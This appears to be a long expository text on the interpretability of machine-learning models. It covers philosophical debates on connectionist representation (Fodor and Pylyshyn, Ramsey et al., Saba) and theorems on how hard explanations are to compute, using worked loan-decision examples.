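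Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading a node over many units doesn't by itself give it constituents, because a part of the pattern counts as a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. They also doubt that meaningful units are enough. A network might represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six units: John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The same six units would be on for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Designers could add more specific units, such as one for John as the person who loves Mary, but they would need about as many units as the language has sentences.

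The bank has the same problem if two people apply together. An explanation that just lists the active concepts would be the same for "Dana can afford the loan and Eli is reliable" and "Eli can afford the loan and Dana is reliable". The rules keep the two cases separate because rule 3 requires the same applicant to meet both conditions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about people. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they argue that only a mind with constituents would reliably have this symmetry. They say little about whether outsiders could understand a machine. They deny that explicit rules distinguish symbolic models from connectionist ones, since a symbolic machine can have a rule built into its workings without storing it as a statement. A machine could therefore be symbolic by their standard and contain no rules that anyone could read.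 They also accept that a network can implement a symbolic machine, so a network can have constituents.

### A network with no part for any one proposition

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small network to show what it might mean to store information without separable parts. They began with the ordinary view of beliefs. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on the train. If Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or both, and there is usually a fact about which he used.

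Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are separate, meaningful states that can cause one conclusion and play no part in another. The loan program is modular in the same way, since its trace shows which rules it used. A semantic network, an older kind of memory model that is symbolic despite its name, is also modular. It stores each proposition as a labelled node linked to the concepts involved, and a researcher can erase one node without changing the rest.

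Their own model, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each proposition as 16 binary digits, so that "dogs have fur" was 11000011 for dogs followed by 00001111 for having fur. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs".

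Their argument runs as follows.

1. On the ordinary view, a belief is a separate state that a person can gain, lose or use without the others.
2. Whenever Network A evaluates a proposition, many of its weights and hidden units take part, and each of them also affects the output for many other propositions.
3. Network A therefore has no separate part that stores "dogs have fur", and it makes no sense to ask whether that information played a role in a particular output.
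4. Networks A and B differ in many places, but no identifiable part of the difference corresponds to "fish have eggs".
5. So nothing in either network matches a belief as people ordinarily think of one.
6. If human memory works like these networks, people don't have beliefs of that kind.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion about people holds only if human memory works like this, and they don't say whether it does. For machine learning, their claim about storage is the important one. If it's right, nobody can explain an output of Network A by citing a stored proposition, the way one can explain the decision on Dana's loan by citing rule 2.

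The comparison between Networks A and B is weak evidence for that claim, because two networks that start from different random weights can end up very different even if they learn the same propositions. A better test would be to take the trained Network A and look for a change that reverses one output and leaves the other fifteen unchanged.

A symbolic model can also lack a separate part for a given proposition. Suppose that a program stores "all mammals have fur", "all mammals have legs" and "dogs are mammals". It contains the information that dogs have fur, but nobody can delete only that information. Removing the first rule also affects what the program contains about other mammals, such as cats, and removing the third also removes the information that dogs have legs. The program is still easier to explain because a reader can see which of the three statements it used.

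Network A also gave the right output for two propositions outside its training set, "cats have legs" (true) and "cats have scales" (false). It seems to have stored something about the similarity between cats and dogs. A search for one part per sentence would miss this information, even if the network stored it in a separable part.

Ramsey and colleagues' answers to several objections matter more for explanation than their original argument does. One objection compares the network to a word processor, which may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses but can still erase it without disturbing other sentences. Network A might likewise store propositions separately in a way that isn't obvious from its weights. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they say critics must show that it is likely.

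Another objection is that the proposition is represented in the activity of the hidden units. When the input was "dogs have fur", the four hidden units had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of four numbers. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. This is a good reply for beliefs but not for explanations of single outputs, because the pattern lasts as long as the network is computing the output.

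Critics then suggested that a belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. The reply is that Clouseau may use his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel, but there is no obvious way to say that one of Network A's dispositions contributed to an output and another didn't. This reply raises a harder problem for anyone who wants to explain networks, because someone who asks which of the things a network has learned led to a particular output is asking for that distinction.

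### The claim that nobody can explain a deep network in concepts

The AI researcher Walid Saba goes much further in an essay for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He argues that explanation requires semantics, meaning an account of what a model's internal states stand for, and that semantics requires a way of combining meanings that can be undone to recover the parts. Deep networks, he says, combine numbers in a way that cannot be undone. He concludes that explainable AI is impossible with deep networks.

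Saba takes his example from a proposal by Browne and Swift. They imagine explaining why a network labelled a photograph "building" by pointing out that hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of only 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". Saba asks where the 0.87 would come from. If the neuron has two inputs, x1 and x2, with weights w1 and w2, then infinitely many combinations satisfy w1x1 + w2x2 = 0.87, so the values that produced it can't be recovered from the total.

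As with Páez's objection about hidden layers, this is a problem only for someone who can't look inside the network. Symbolic operations lose information too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine infers P from "P and Q", and nobody can recover Q from P alone, but someone reading the machine's tape can, because the original expression is still there. Similarly, a reader can't learn Dana's income from "approve" but can find it in the trace. Both kinds of model allow a complete record of a run, but the symbolic record consists of statements and the network's consists of numbers.

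Saba attributes the second premise to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they don't make meaning depend on constituents. In their example, the node for "A and B" has a meaning, and they object only that it has no meaningful parts. Saba himself says that groups of hidden units usually represent recognisable features, such as a cat's whiskers, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no group of neurons has a meaning anyone could extract.

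In a second essay in Communications of the ACM, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba describes the small features inside networks as semantically meaningless. He again disagrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn, who call the features in connectionist theories ordinary semantic features, even if no English word matches them. He compares two robots that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can handle any numbers and explain its answer. The other has learned from examples, and Saba treats it as an approximate look-up table that finds the most similar expression it has seen.

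Whether a trained network is a look-up table depends on what it has learned, and Network A's outputs for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales" went beyond its examples. The robot example also conflates a machine's ability to explain arithmetic with people's ability to explain the machine. Engineers can completely explain a pocket calculator they designed, even though it can't explain anything itself.

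### Structure that no single unit shows

Connectionists had an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn by 1990. Chater and Oaksford (1990) point out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had made many attempts to build structured representations in networks, so the main disagreement couldn't be about whether representations should have structure. A related reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that a pattern of activity can have separable parts even if no individual unit does.

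A small example based on the loan rules shows how. Let a be 1 if the applicant can afford the loan, let b be 1 if the applicant is reliable, and let each be 0 otherwise. One unit holds a + b and another holds a − b.

| Applicant | Unit 1 (a + b) | Unit 2 (a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Can afford the loan and is reliable | 2 | 0 |
| Can afford the loan only | 1 | 1 |
| Is reliable only | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

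Neither unit alone represents reliability. An applicant may be reliable or unreliable when unit 1 has an activation of 1, and also when unit 2 has an activation of 0. But half the sum of the two units is always a, and half the difference is always b. This makes it possible to edit one fact alone. Subtracting 1 from unit 1 and adding 1 to unit 2 changes a reliable applicant into an unreliable one without changing affordability. An output of max(0, unit 1 − 1) approves exactly the applicants that rule 3 approves.

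The representation is distributed, since each fact affects both units, but the facts are as separable as they are in the rules. So even if every unit is involved in many things, that doesn't imply that nothing in the network stands for one thing. The example doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about who loves whom, because it has only one applicant and no roles to keep apart.

It is also easy to read only because the formulas for the two units are known. A trained network doesn't come with such formulas, and with thousands of units there are too many sums and differences to try them all. The search is even harder if the superposition hypothesis is correct and networks store more features than they have units.

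### Names that mislead

The names in a symbolic program can mislead people about what its parts do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as evidence of what the parts did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". His remedy, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), was to rename the program's main loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

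Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* extends the test. One of McDermott's targets was a program that recorded happiness as a state of mind by linking two labelled nodes. If someone replaces every name, the record becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), and a reader can no longer tell that it is about happiness.

Renaming the terms in the loan program does less harm, removing only their link to loans. With new names, the program reads: if G1 is at least three times G2, then G3; if G4 is zero, then G5; if G3 and G5, then G6. It makes the same decisions as before. Because its structure is unchanged, a reader can still see that G6 needs both G3 and G5, change one rule alone, and follow a run step by step.

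If the reader then learns that G1 is yearly income, G2 is yearly repayments and G4 is the number of payments missed in two years, they can recover most of the meaning, but not the word "reliable". The program has only G5, which holds for anyone with no missed payments, including someone who has never borrowed. "The program approved Dana because she is reliable" sounds reasonable but may be false, while "because she had missed no payments in two years" accurately describes what the program computed.

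Renaming a symbol everywhere in a symbolic machine doesn't change what the machine does, because the rules depend on the same symbol appearing in rule 2 and rule 3. The English spelling is for the reader. This also qualifies Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark that changing a symbolic machine's symbols changes what it does, whereas swapping a network's labels changes nothing. Their claim about symbolic machines is true if someone changes a symbol in only one place.

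Researchers who study networks can make McDermott's mistake as easily as programmers can. Mitchell finds it in the names of tests, since a high score on a "reading comprehension" test may come from statistical shortcuts that have little to do with comprehension. Someone who labels neuron 41435 "hubcaps" because it responds to hubcaps in a few dozen photographs risks the same mistake.

### What experiments could settle

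The definition of the rule language guarantees that the condition in rule 3 gets its meaning from its parts, so no experiment could show otherwise. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that a pattern can be spread over units without having constituents is also a matter of logic, as is the point that such a pattern can have separable parts, which the two-unit example proves.

What a particular trained network contains is an empirical question. To test the claim that Network A has no separable part for "dogs have fur", researchers could try to remove that proposition without disturbing the others. Repeated failure would support Ramsey and colleagues' claim but not prove it, since a better method might succeed later, while a single success would refute the claim for that network. Likewise, finding only rough descriptions of a network would not prove that an exact one is impossible, but finding an exact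 description in ordinary concepts would refute Smolensky's hypothesis for that network.

Saba's claim that the features inside networks are meaningless is the easiest to test, because it is universal and one counterexample would refute it. Researchers would need to find a unit, or a combination of units, that responds consistently to something people can name. Since a network may contain information it never uses, they would then need to change the activation and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the name. Names in symbolic programs need a similar check. The bank can test whether "reliable" is accurate by counting how many of the applicants who met rule 2 repaid their loans.

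## Theorems on how hard explanations are to compute

Suppose a neural network refuses someone a loan, and they ask what they could have changed to get approved. The answer depends only on which applications the network approves, so nobody has to interpret its hidden units. A decision tree that approved the same applications would give the same answer, but a computer might find it much faster using the tree. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define interpretability by this difference in computational difficulty. They call trees more interpretable than networks with respect to a question if the question falls into a lower complexity class for trees than for networks. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, have a mathematical counterpart.

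### Three questions about a model's outputs

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses machine learning to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. The editor might instead say that the system rejects anything over ten pages in type smaller than 11 point, or that it accepts only one in twenty of the papers that don't cite the journal. These replies answer different questions, which have exact definitions for models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1:

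- Minimum change: what is the smallest number of inputs that someone must flip to change the output?
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take?
- Counting completions: if someone fixes some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

The model "x1 or x2" outputs 1 when at least one of those inputs is on, and a third input, x3, makes no difference to its output.

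| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Minimum change | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 (flip x1 or x2) | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 (flip x1) | x1 = 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 (flip x1 and x2) | x1 = 1 alone, or x2 = 1 alone |

Fixing x1 = 0 leaves four completions, one for each way to fill in x2 and x3, and the output is 1 in the two where x2 = 1. Fixing x1 = 1 gives the output 1 in all four completions, which again shows that x1 = 1 is a sufficient reason. Fixing only x3 gives the output 1 in three of the four completions, the same proportion as with nothing fixed.

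A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, but it can still be larger than the smallest one. Suppose the model is "x1, or both x2 and x3", and all three inputs are 1. Then x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together guarantee the output, and neither does so alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. But x1 = 1 is a smaller reason, because it guarantees the output by itself. For many models, finding a subset-minimal reason takes much less computation than finding the smallest one.

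The answers to all three questions depend only on a model's outputs, so they would be the same for the counting network and the difference network for exclusive-or.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem. Four classes matter most here.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

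NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can flipping at most five inputs change this network's output?" is in NP, because the flipped input is the proof and running the network on it checks the proof. Finding that input may take far longer than checking it. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this set of values a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because one counterexample shows that it isn't.

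Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible response, such as whether a chess player has a move that keeps the queen safe whatever the opponent plays next. The question of whether some set of five input values guarantees a given output has the same form. Someone who guesses the right five values still has to show that no setting of the other inputs changes the output, which is itself a coNP question.

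#P ("sharp P") contains counting questions, such as how many completions give the output 1. Researchers widely believe that it is harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

A question is hard for a class if a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for answering every question in the class. It is complete for the class if it is also in the class. These terms let us summarize the results of Barceló and colleagues in a small table. The results include a fourth question, whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason.

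| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The tree-like diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same input twice. The linear models, called perceptrons, add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The networks have one or more hidden layers of ReLU units. Every question is easier to answer for tree-like diagrams than for networks, and all but the last are also easier for linear models than for networks, so the theorems largely agree with the usual ranking.

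### Reading a tree and searching a network

A decision tree for "x1 or x2" tests x1 first. If x1 is 1, the tree outputs 1; otherwise it tests x2 and outputs that value. To find the minimum change for the input (1, 1, 0), a computer works up from the bottom of the tree, counting the flips needed to reach a 0 from each test. From the test of x2, it takes one flip, because x2 is 1. From the test of x1, at the top of the tree, it takes two, because x1 must also be flipped to reach the test of x2, so the minimum change is two flips.

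The computer visits each node of the tree once, and the flips can't conflict because no path tests an input twice. It counts the same way, recording at each node the proportion of completions below it that lead to a 1. For a tree with a million leaves, this takes a few million steps.

A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each input and compares the total with a threshold. To find the fewest flipped inputs that would change the output, a computer can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would push the total towards the threshold, then flip them in that order until the output changes. Counting is harder because the computer must find how many of the possible combinations of weights reach the threshold. But Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count them quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can quickly approximate the count for any linear model. Under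 standard assumptions, neither is possible for networks.

Networks are harder because they can contain any logical circuit. A unit that computes relu(1 − x) reverses an input, and one that computes relu(x1 + x2 − 1) is active only when both inputs are on, as in the counting network. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A network can represent this with one input per junction, which is on if the junction has a camera, and an output that is 1 only if the cameras cover every street. When all the inputs are off, the minimum change is the fewest cameras the town needs. This problem is called vertex cover, and it is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues use it to prove that minimum change is NP-complete for networks.

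The obvious way to answer such a question is to try every combination of input values. A network with 50 binary inputs has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second. Ten more inputs would multiply the time by 1,024. Clever programs can skip large parts of the search, but nobody has a method that always avoids it.

### Shallow and deep networks

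The classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already as hard as they get with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, which measures how computation time depends on a chosen quantity as well as on the overall size. For example, checking whether k cameras are enough takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map, so even a huge map is manageable if k is small. No such method seems to exist for finding k junctions that are all directly connected to one another by streets, although that problem is also NP-complete.

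On a finer scale of this kind, minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More generally, it is harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for those with 3t + 3, for any positive whole number t. The proof limits how many digits each weight can have and assumes that all the levels of the scale are distinct.

The theorem supports the belief that depth makes networks harder to explain, but only for one question and only when the difference in depth is large. For instance, it doesn't show that a 12-layer network is harder to explain than a 6-layer one.

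### Symbolic models that are hard to explain

The table contains an exception to the usual ranking. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees but in P for linear models, while counting completions is in P for trees but #P-complete for linear models. Which kind of model is more interpretable on this definition therefore depends on the question.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard for decision trees. Suppose a tree refuses an applicant. For every path that ends in approval, a sufficient reason must include at least one of the applicant's values that rules it out. Several values may rule out the same path, and one value may rule out several paths, so finding the fewest values that rule out every path resembles the camera problem. A subset-minimal reason is easier to find. The computer starts with all the applicant's values and drops each one if the remaining values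 still guarantee the refusal.

Even that method fails for rule lists. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard for a single rule list or an unordered set of rules, even if all the conditions are short. Suppose a long list has rules that predict yes, followed by a default of no. To find out whether three given values guarantee a yes, you have to check that the rules together cover every combination of the other values, and the rules may overlap in complicated ways. In a tree, each example follows exactly one path, so overlaps don't arise.

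This qualifies the observation by Angelino and colleagues that every rule list is also a decision tree. The observation is true if a branch can test a whole condition at once, but the theorems concern trees that test one input per branch. If a computer could always convert rule lists into such trees quickly, it could also find subset-minimal reasons for rule lists quickly, and P would equal NP. The list that predicts reoffending is short enough to check by hand, so this is not a problem for it.

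Combining readable models can make explanations harder to compute. In a random forest, many decision trees decide by majority vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that forests fall into the same complexity classes as neural networks on all four questions in the table. This is true even when each tree is small, but most of the questions become easier when there are few trees, because a computer can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, whereas 50 such trees have 10¹⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

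Combining just two linear models can make explanations hard to compute, even though each model is simple on its own. Suppose each input has a number attached. One model votes yes if the numbers of the inputs that are on add up to at least 500, and the other votes yes if they add up to at most 500. Both vote yes only when the total is exactly 500, so finding out whether they can ever agree on yes means finding out whether some of the numbers add up to exactly 500. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof.

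Trees are also easy to explain only for certain questions. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies FOIL, a logical language for writing questions about a model. Some questions chain many phrases of the form "there is a case such that, for every case…". NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the first two levels of an endless series of classes that allow longer and longer chains. For every level, the paper shows that some fixed FOIL question about decision trees is hard for that level. It then presents a more restricted language that covers minimum changes, sufficient reasons and several other kinds of explanation. To answer any fixed question in this language about a tree, a computer needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

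### Networks that are easy to explain

Just as some symbolic models are hard to explain, some networks are easy. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study models that calculate a separate score for each input and add up the scores:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ).

In a neural additive model, each fᵢ is a network that takes only one input. Suppose such a model approves a loan when its scores add up to 0 or more. One applicant scores 4 for income, 2 for payment record and −1 for age, for a total of 5. The lowest possible scores are −3, −1 and −2 respectively, so changing one of these inputs could lower the total by up to 7, 3 or 1. If only income stays fixed, the total can drop by at most 3 + 1 = 4, to 1, and the model still approves the loan. Income is therefore a sufficient reason. No smaller one exists, because letting all three inputs vary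 could lower the total by 11, to −6, and the model would then reject the loan.

This method works for any number of inputs. The computer fixes the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest possible drop, until the others can't change the output. With 50 inputs that can each take ten values, it calculates 500 scores, although there are 10⁵⁰ possible applicants. Minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason are therefore both in P. The smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute for these networks than for decision trees.

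The advantage depends on each input having a short list of possible values. If an input can be any number in a wide range, finding the lowest score that its network can produce may be hard, and minimum change becomes NP-complete again. Minimum change stays in P if the components are smooth curves called splines. Counting completions is #P-complete for all additive models.

It also depends on the inputs not interacting, but in many real problems they do. For example, whether a given repayment is affordable may depend on income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers models whose components can take several inputs at once. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason for these models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general, even if no component takes more than some fixed number of inputs.

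Refaeli and colleagues get around this in two ways. If few components share inputs, they can still use solvers to find the smallest reasons. Otherwise, they use a stricter test, called strong sufficiency, that treats the components separately. Suppose two components share the input x2, and the other inputs are fixed. The components score −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the fixed inputs guarantee a positive total. The stricter test adds each component's lowest score, even though these come from different values of x2. That gives −4, so the test rejects the fixed inputs as a reason. Any reason that passes is sufficient, although a smaller one may exist.

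On nine benchmarks, these methods gave much smaller explanations than the usual method of dropping inputs one at a time, and were often faster. The models were also more accurate than additive networks without interactions.

The results for trees, forests and additive networks suggest that the difficulty of computing an explanation depends more on how a model's parts combine than on whether they are symbols or numbers. A computer can handle separate paths or scores one at a time, but it can't do this when rules overlap, trees vote or components share inputs.

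### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other inputs, including ways that would never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Certain pixels might guarantee the answer "0" for every image of a 0 or a 1. But if a picture of a cat has the same pixels and the tree labels it "1", those pixels aren't a sufficient reason.

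One remedy is to train a second model to recognise realistic inputs, and to require the guarantee only for those. Amir and colleagues prove that how hard it is to compute an explanation then depends mainly on how hard the second model is to explain. Recognising every realistic image of a 0 or a 1 is probably much harder than telling them apart, so the second model may have to be a neural network. In that case, even finding a subset-minimal reason becomes NP-hard for the tree. Linear models lose their advantage too, since finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from P to Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

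Trees and linear models therefore do better in the table partly because the results count all inputs equally, including impossible applicants and meaningless images. If explanations must ignore such inputs, a tree may be as hard to explain as the network used to screen them out.

### Explaining a whole model

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that some global explanations are much easier to compute than local ones, even though global explanations cover every output.

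A strict global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values always settle the output. It has to include every input that ever makes a difference, which may be nearly all of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore study a version based on probability. In the local version, someone fixes the chosen inputs at their values in a particular case, draws the rest at random, and asks how often the output stays the same. The global version averages this probability over all cases. For "x1 or x2", with each input equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probabilities are:

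| Inputs fixed | Local, for the input (1, 0, 0) | Global |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| x1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x2 lowers the local probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because setting x2 to 0 removes one of the ways to get a 1. But fixing another input can never lower the global probability. Fixing inputs sorts the cases into groups, and if a proportion p of a group has the output 1, then two random members of the group have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting a group into smaller ones can't lower the average of this probability.

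This makes a simple method reliable. Suppose the target is a global probability of at least 0.7. The computer starts with all three inputs fixed and repeatedly releases the one that lowers the probability least. Releasing x3 doesn't lower it at all, and releasing x2 lowers it to 3/4. Releasing x1 as well would lower it to 5/8, so the computer stops and returns x1. No smaller subset of the remaining inputs can reach the target, because releasing inputs never raises the global probability.

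That reasoning fails for local explanations. For the input (1, 0, 0), fixing x2 misses the target of 0.7, but fixing nothing meets it. So a set may not be minimal even if removing any single input from it would miss the target.

The method also needs the probabilities, and calculating them over every possible input could take a long search. On a fixed dataset, they are averages over a limited number of records, so running the model a manageable number of times is enough to calculate them. Bassan and colleagues conclude that finding subset-minimal global reasons on a fixed dataset is in P for any model that runs quickly. The corresponding local task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. For single decision trees, this contrast between global and local tasks holds even without a dataset, provided that the inputs vary independently.

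There is a similar gap when explanations only need to be approximate. Consider the task of finding the smallest set of inputs that, when changed, alters a model's output often enough. If the inputs vary independently, a fast method can find a global set that is larger than the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any such limit for the local version on networks and ensembles of trees, even if the dataset has only one record.

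These global explanations list the inputs that matter but don't describe how they combine. For example, "x1 or x2" and exclusive-or both have x1 and x2 as their strict global sufficient reason. Because the explanations are restricted to a dataset, models that agree on every input the method tries will get the same explanation, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that when there are many inputs, a dataset covers only a negligible part of the possible combinations of values, and explanations based on it can miss complicated interactions. Their method chooses which combinations to try, and works for any model whose outputs it can observe. It looks for the set of at most k inputs with the highest global probability, and with high confidence returns a set whose global probability is within ε of the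 highest. The running time depends on (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values an input can take. If c is 2 and ε is 0.1, this is about 41 million for k = 4 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for k = 8, so the guarantee is practical only for small sets of inputs.

### Worst cases and human readers

The hardness results all concern worst cases. No fast method works for every model in a class, but a particular network may be easy to explain. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its 50 inputs are on. Flipping any one input changes the output, so the minimum number of flips needed is always 1, and someone who knows what the network computes doesn't need to search for it.

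Another limit of the theorems is that they measure computational difficulty relative to the size of the model. A decision tree for the same function has to test all 50 inputs on every path, so it has 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵. A network built like the counting network needs only 50 hidden units. Finding the minimum change is in P for trees, but an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree is little practical help when the tree is this large.

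Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that accepting an answer that isn't the best, as people often do in practice, doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. They score a proposed change by its cost plus a penalty for missing the requested output. For networks with a single hidden layer, and for forests that average the outputs of their trees, no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one unless P = NP. They note that methods without guarantees still often find useful changes, and suggest that researchers study average cases and aim for reasonable explanations instead of optimal ones. They think some kinds of model may be unsuitable for applications that require the exact answer. Their proofs assume discrete inputs, such as yes or no, and they describe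 continuous inputs as largely unexplored.

Most of the results also depend on P and NP being different, which researchers generally believe but nobody had proved by early December 2026. If P equalled NP, minimum changes and smallest sufficient reasons would be in P for trees, linear models and networks, and the differences between the models on those two questions would disappear.

Most definitions of interpretability refer to people, so Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it should be defined by how hard explanations are to compute. In seconds, a computer can find the smallest change to an input that would change the output of a decision tree with a million leaves, but a person given that answer may still have no idea how the tree works. People can often follow a short rule list without a computer, even though explanations for rule lists in general are hard to compute. Experiments are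 needed to find out how well people understand each kind of model.

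## Theorems on how short, faithful and unique an explanation can be

Suppose a model takes ten yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a list of 1,024 bits, one for each combination, describes the model completely. An explanation would ideally be much shorter than this list, but most functions of this kind have no exact description that is much shorter, whether in rules, weights or any other form.

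The proof is a counting argument. Each of the 1,024 answers can be yes or no, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. There are only 2¹⁰¹⁴ − 1 strings of fewer than 1,014 bits, and in any given language each string describes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 1,000 can therefore have a description that short. Changing the language can change which functions have short descriptions, but the same limit applies.

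Descriptions can be shorter if they may contain mistakes. A description that may be wrong about 102 of the 1,024 inputs can stand for every function that differs from it on at most 102 inputs, and there are up to 2⁴⁷⁹ of those. The same kind of counting then gives a minimum length for each level of accuracy, and fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description shorter than that.

| Share of inputs the description gets right | Minimum length in bits |
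|---|---|
| 100% | 1,014 |
| At least 99% | 935 |
| At least 90% | 535 |
| At least 75% | 183 |

Getting half the inputs right takes a single bit, which says whether yes or no is the more common answer.

### Why learned functions are not typical

A typical function in this count looks like a record of 1,024 coin tosses. Someone who knew 1,023 of the answers would still have to guess the last one, so no training procedure could learn such a function from examples. If a model predicts new cases well, the task must contain some regularity, which can be used to shorten the description. For example, the rule "yes if an odd number of inputs are on" gives all 1,024 answers in one sentence.

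However, a short description of the task may not be an exact description of the model. If a network is right in 95% of cases and its mistakes follow no pattern, an exact description must also list the mistakes.

The counting argument shows that no method can give a short, exact explanation of every possible model, but it doesn't show that any particular network lacks one.

### Description length

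The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length. The translator's length is negligible for a function that needs billions of bits, but it could exceed the length of the program for a function of ten inputs.

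K(f) depends on the function and not on the model's form, so a decision tree and a network that always give the same outputs have the same complexity. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, K(f) is at most 16 billion bits plus the length of a short program to run the network, but it could be far lower. No program can calculate K(f) for every function. Finding a short program that computes f proves that K(f) is small, but failing to find one doesn't prove that K(f) is large.

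*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. It represents interpretability as a limit on K(g). The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

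This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of K, and a single disagreement among billions of inputs satisfies it. Rao's general lower bound on error likewise concerns only the worst input. The theorem also assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole function, which isn't necessary to explain why a bank refused one applicant.

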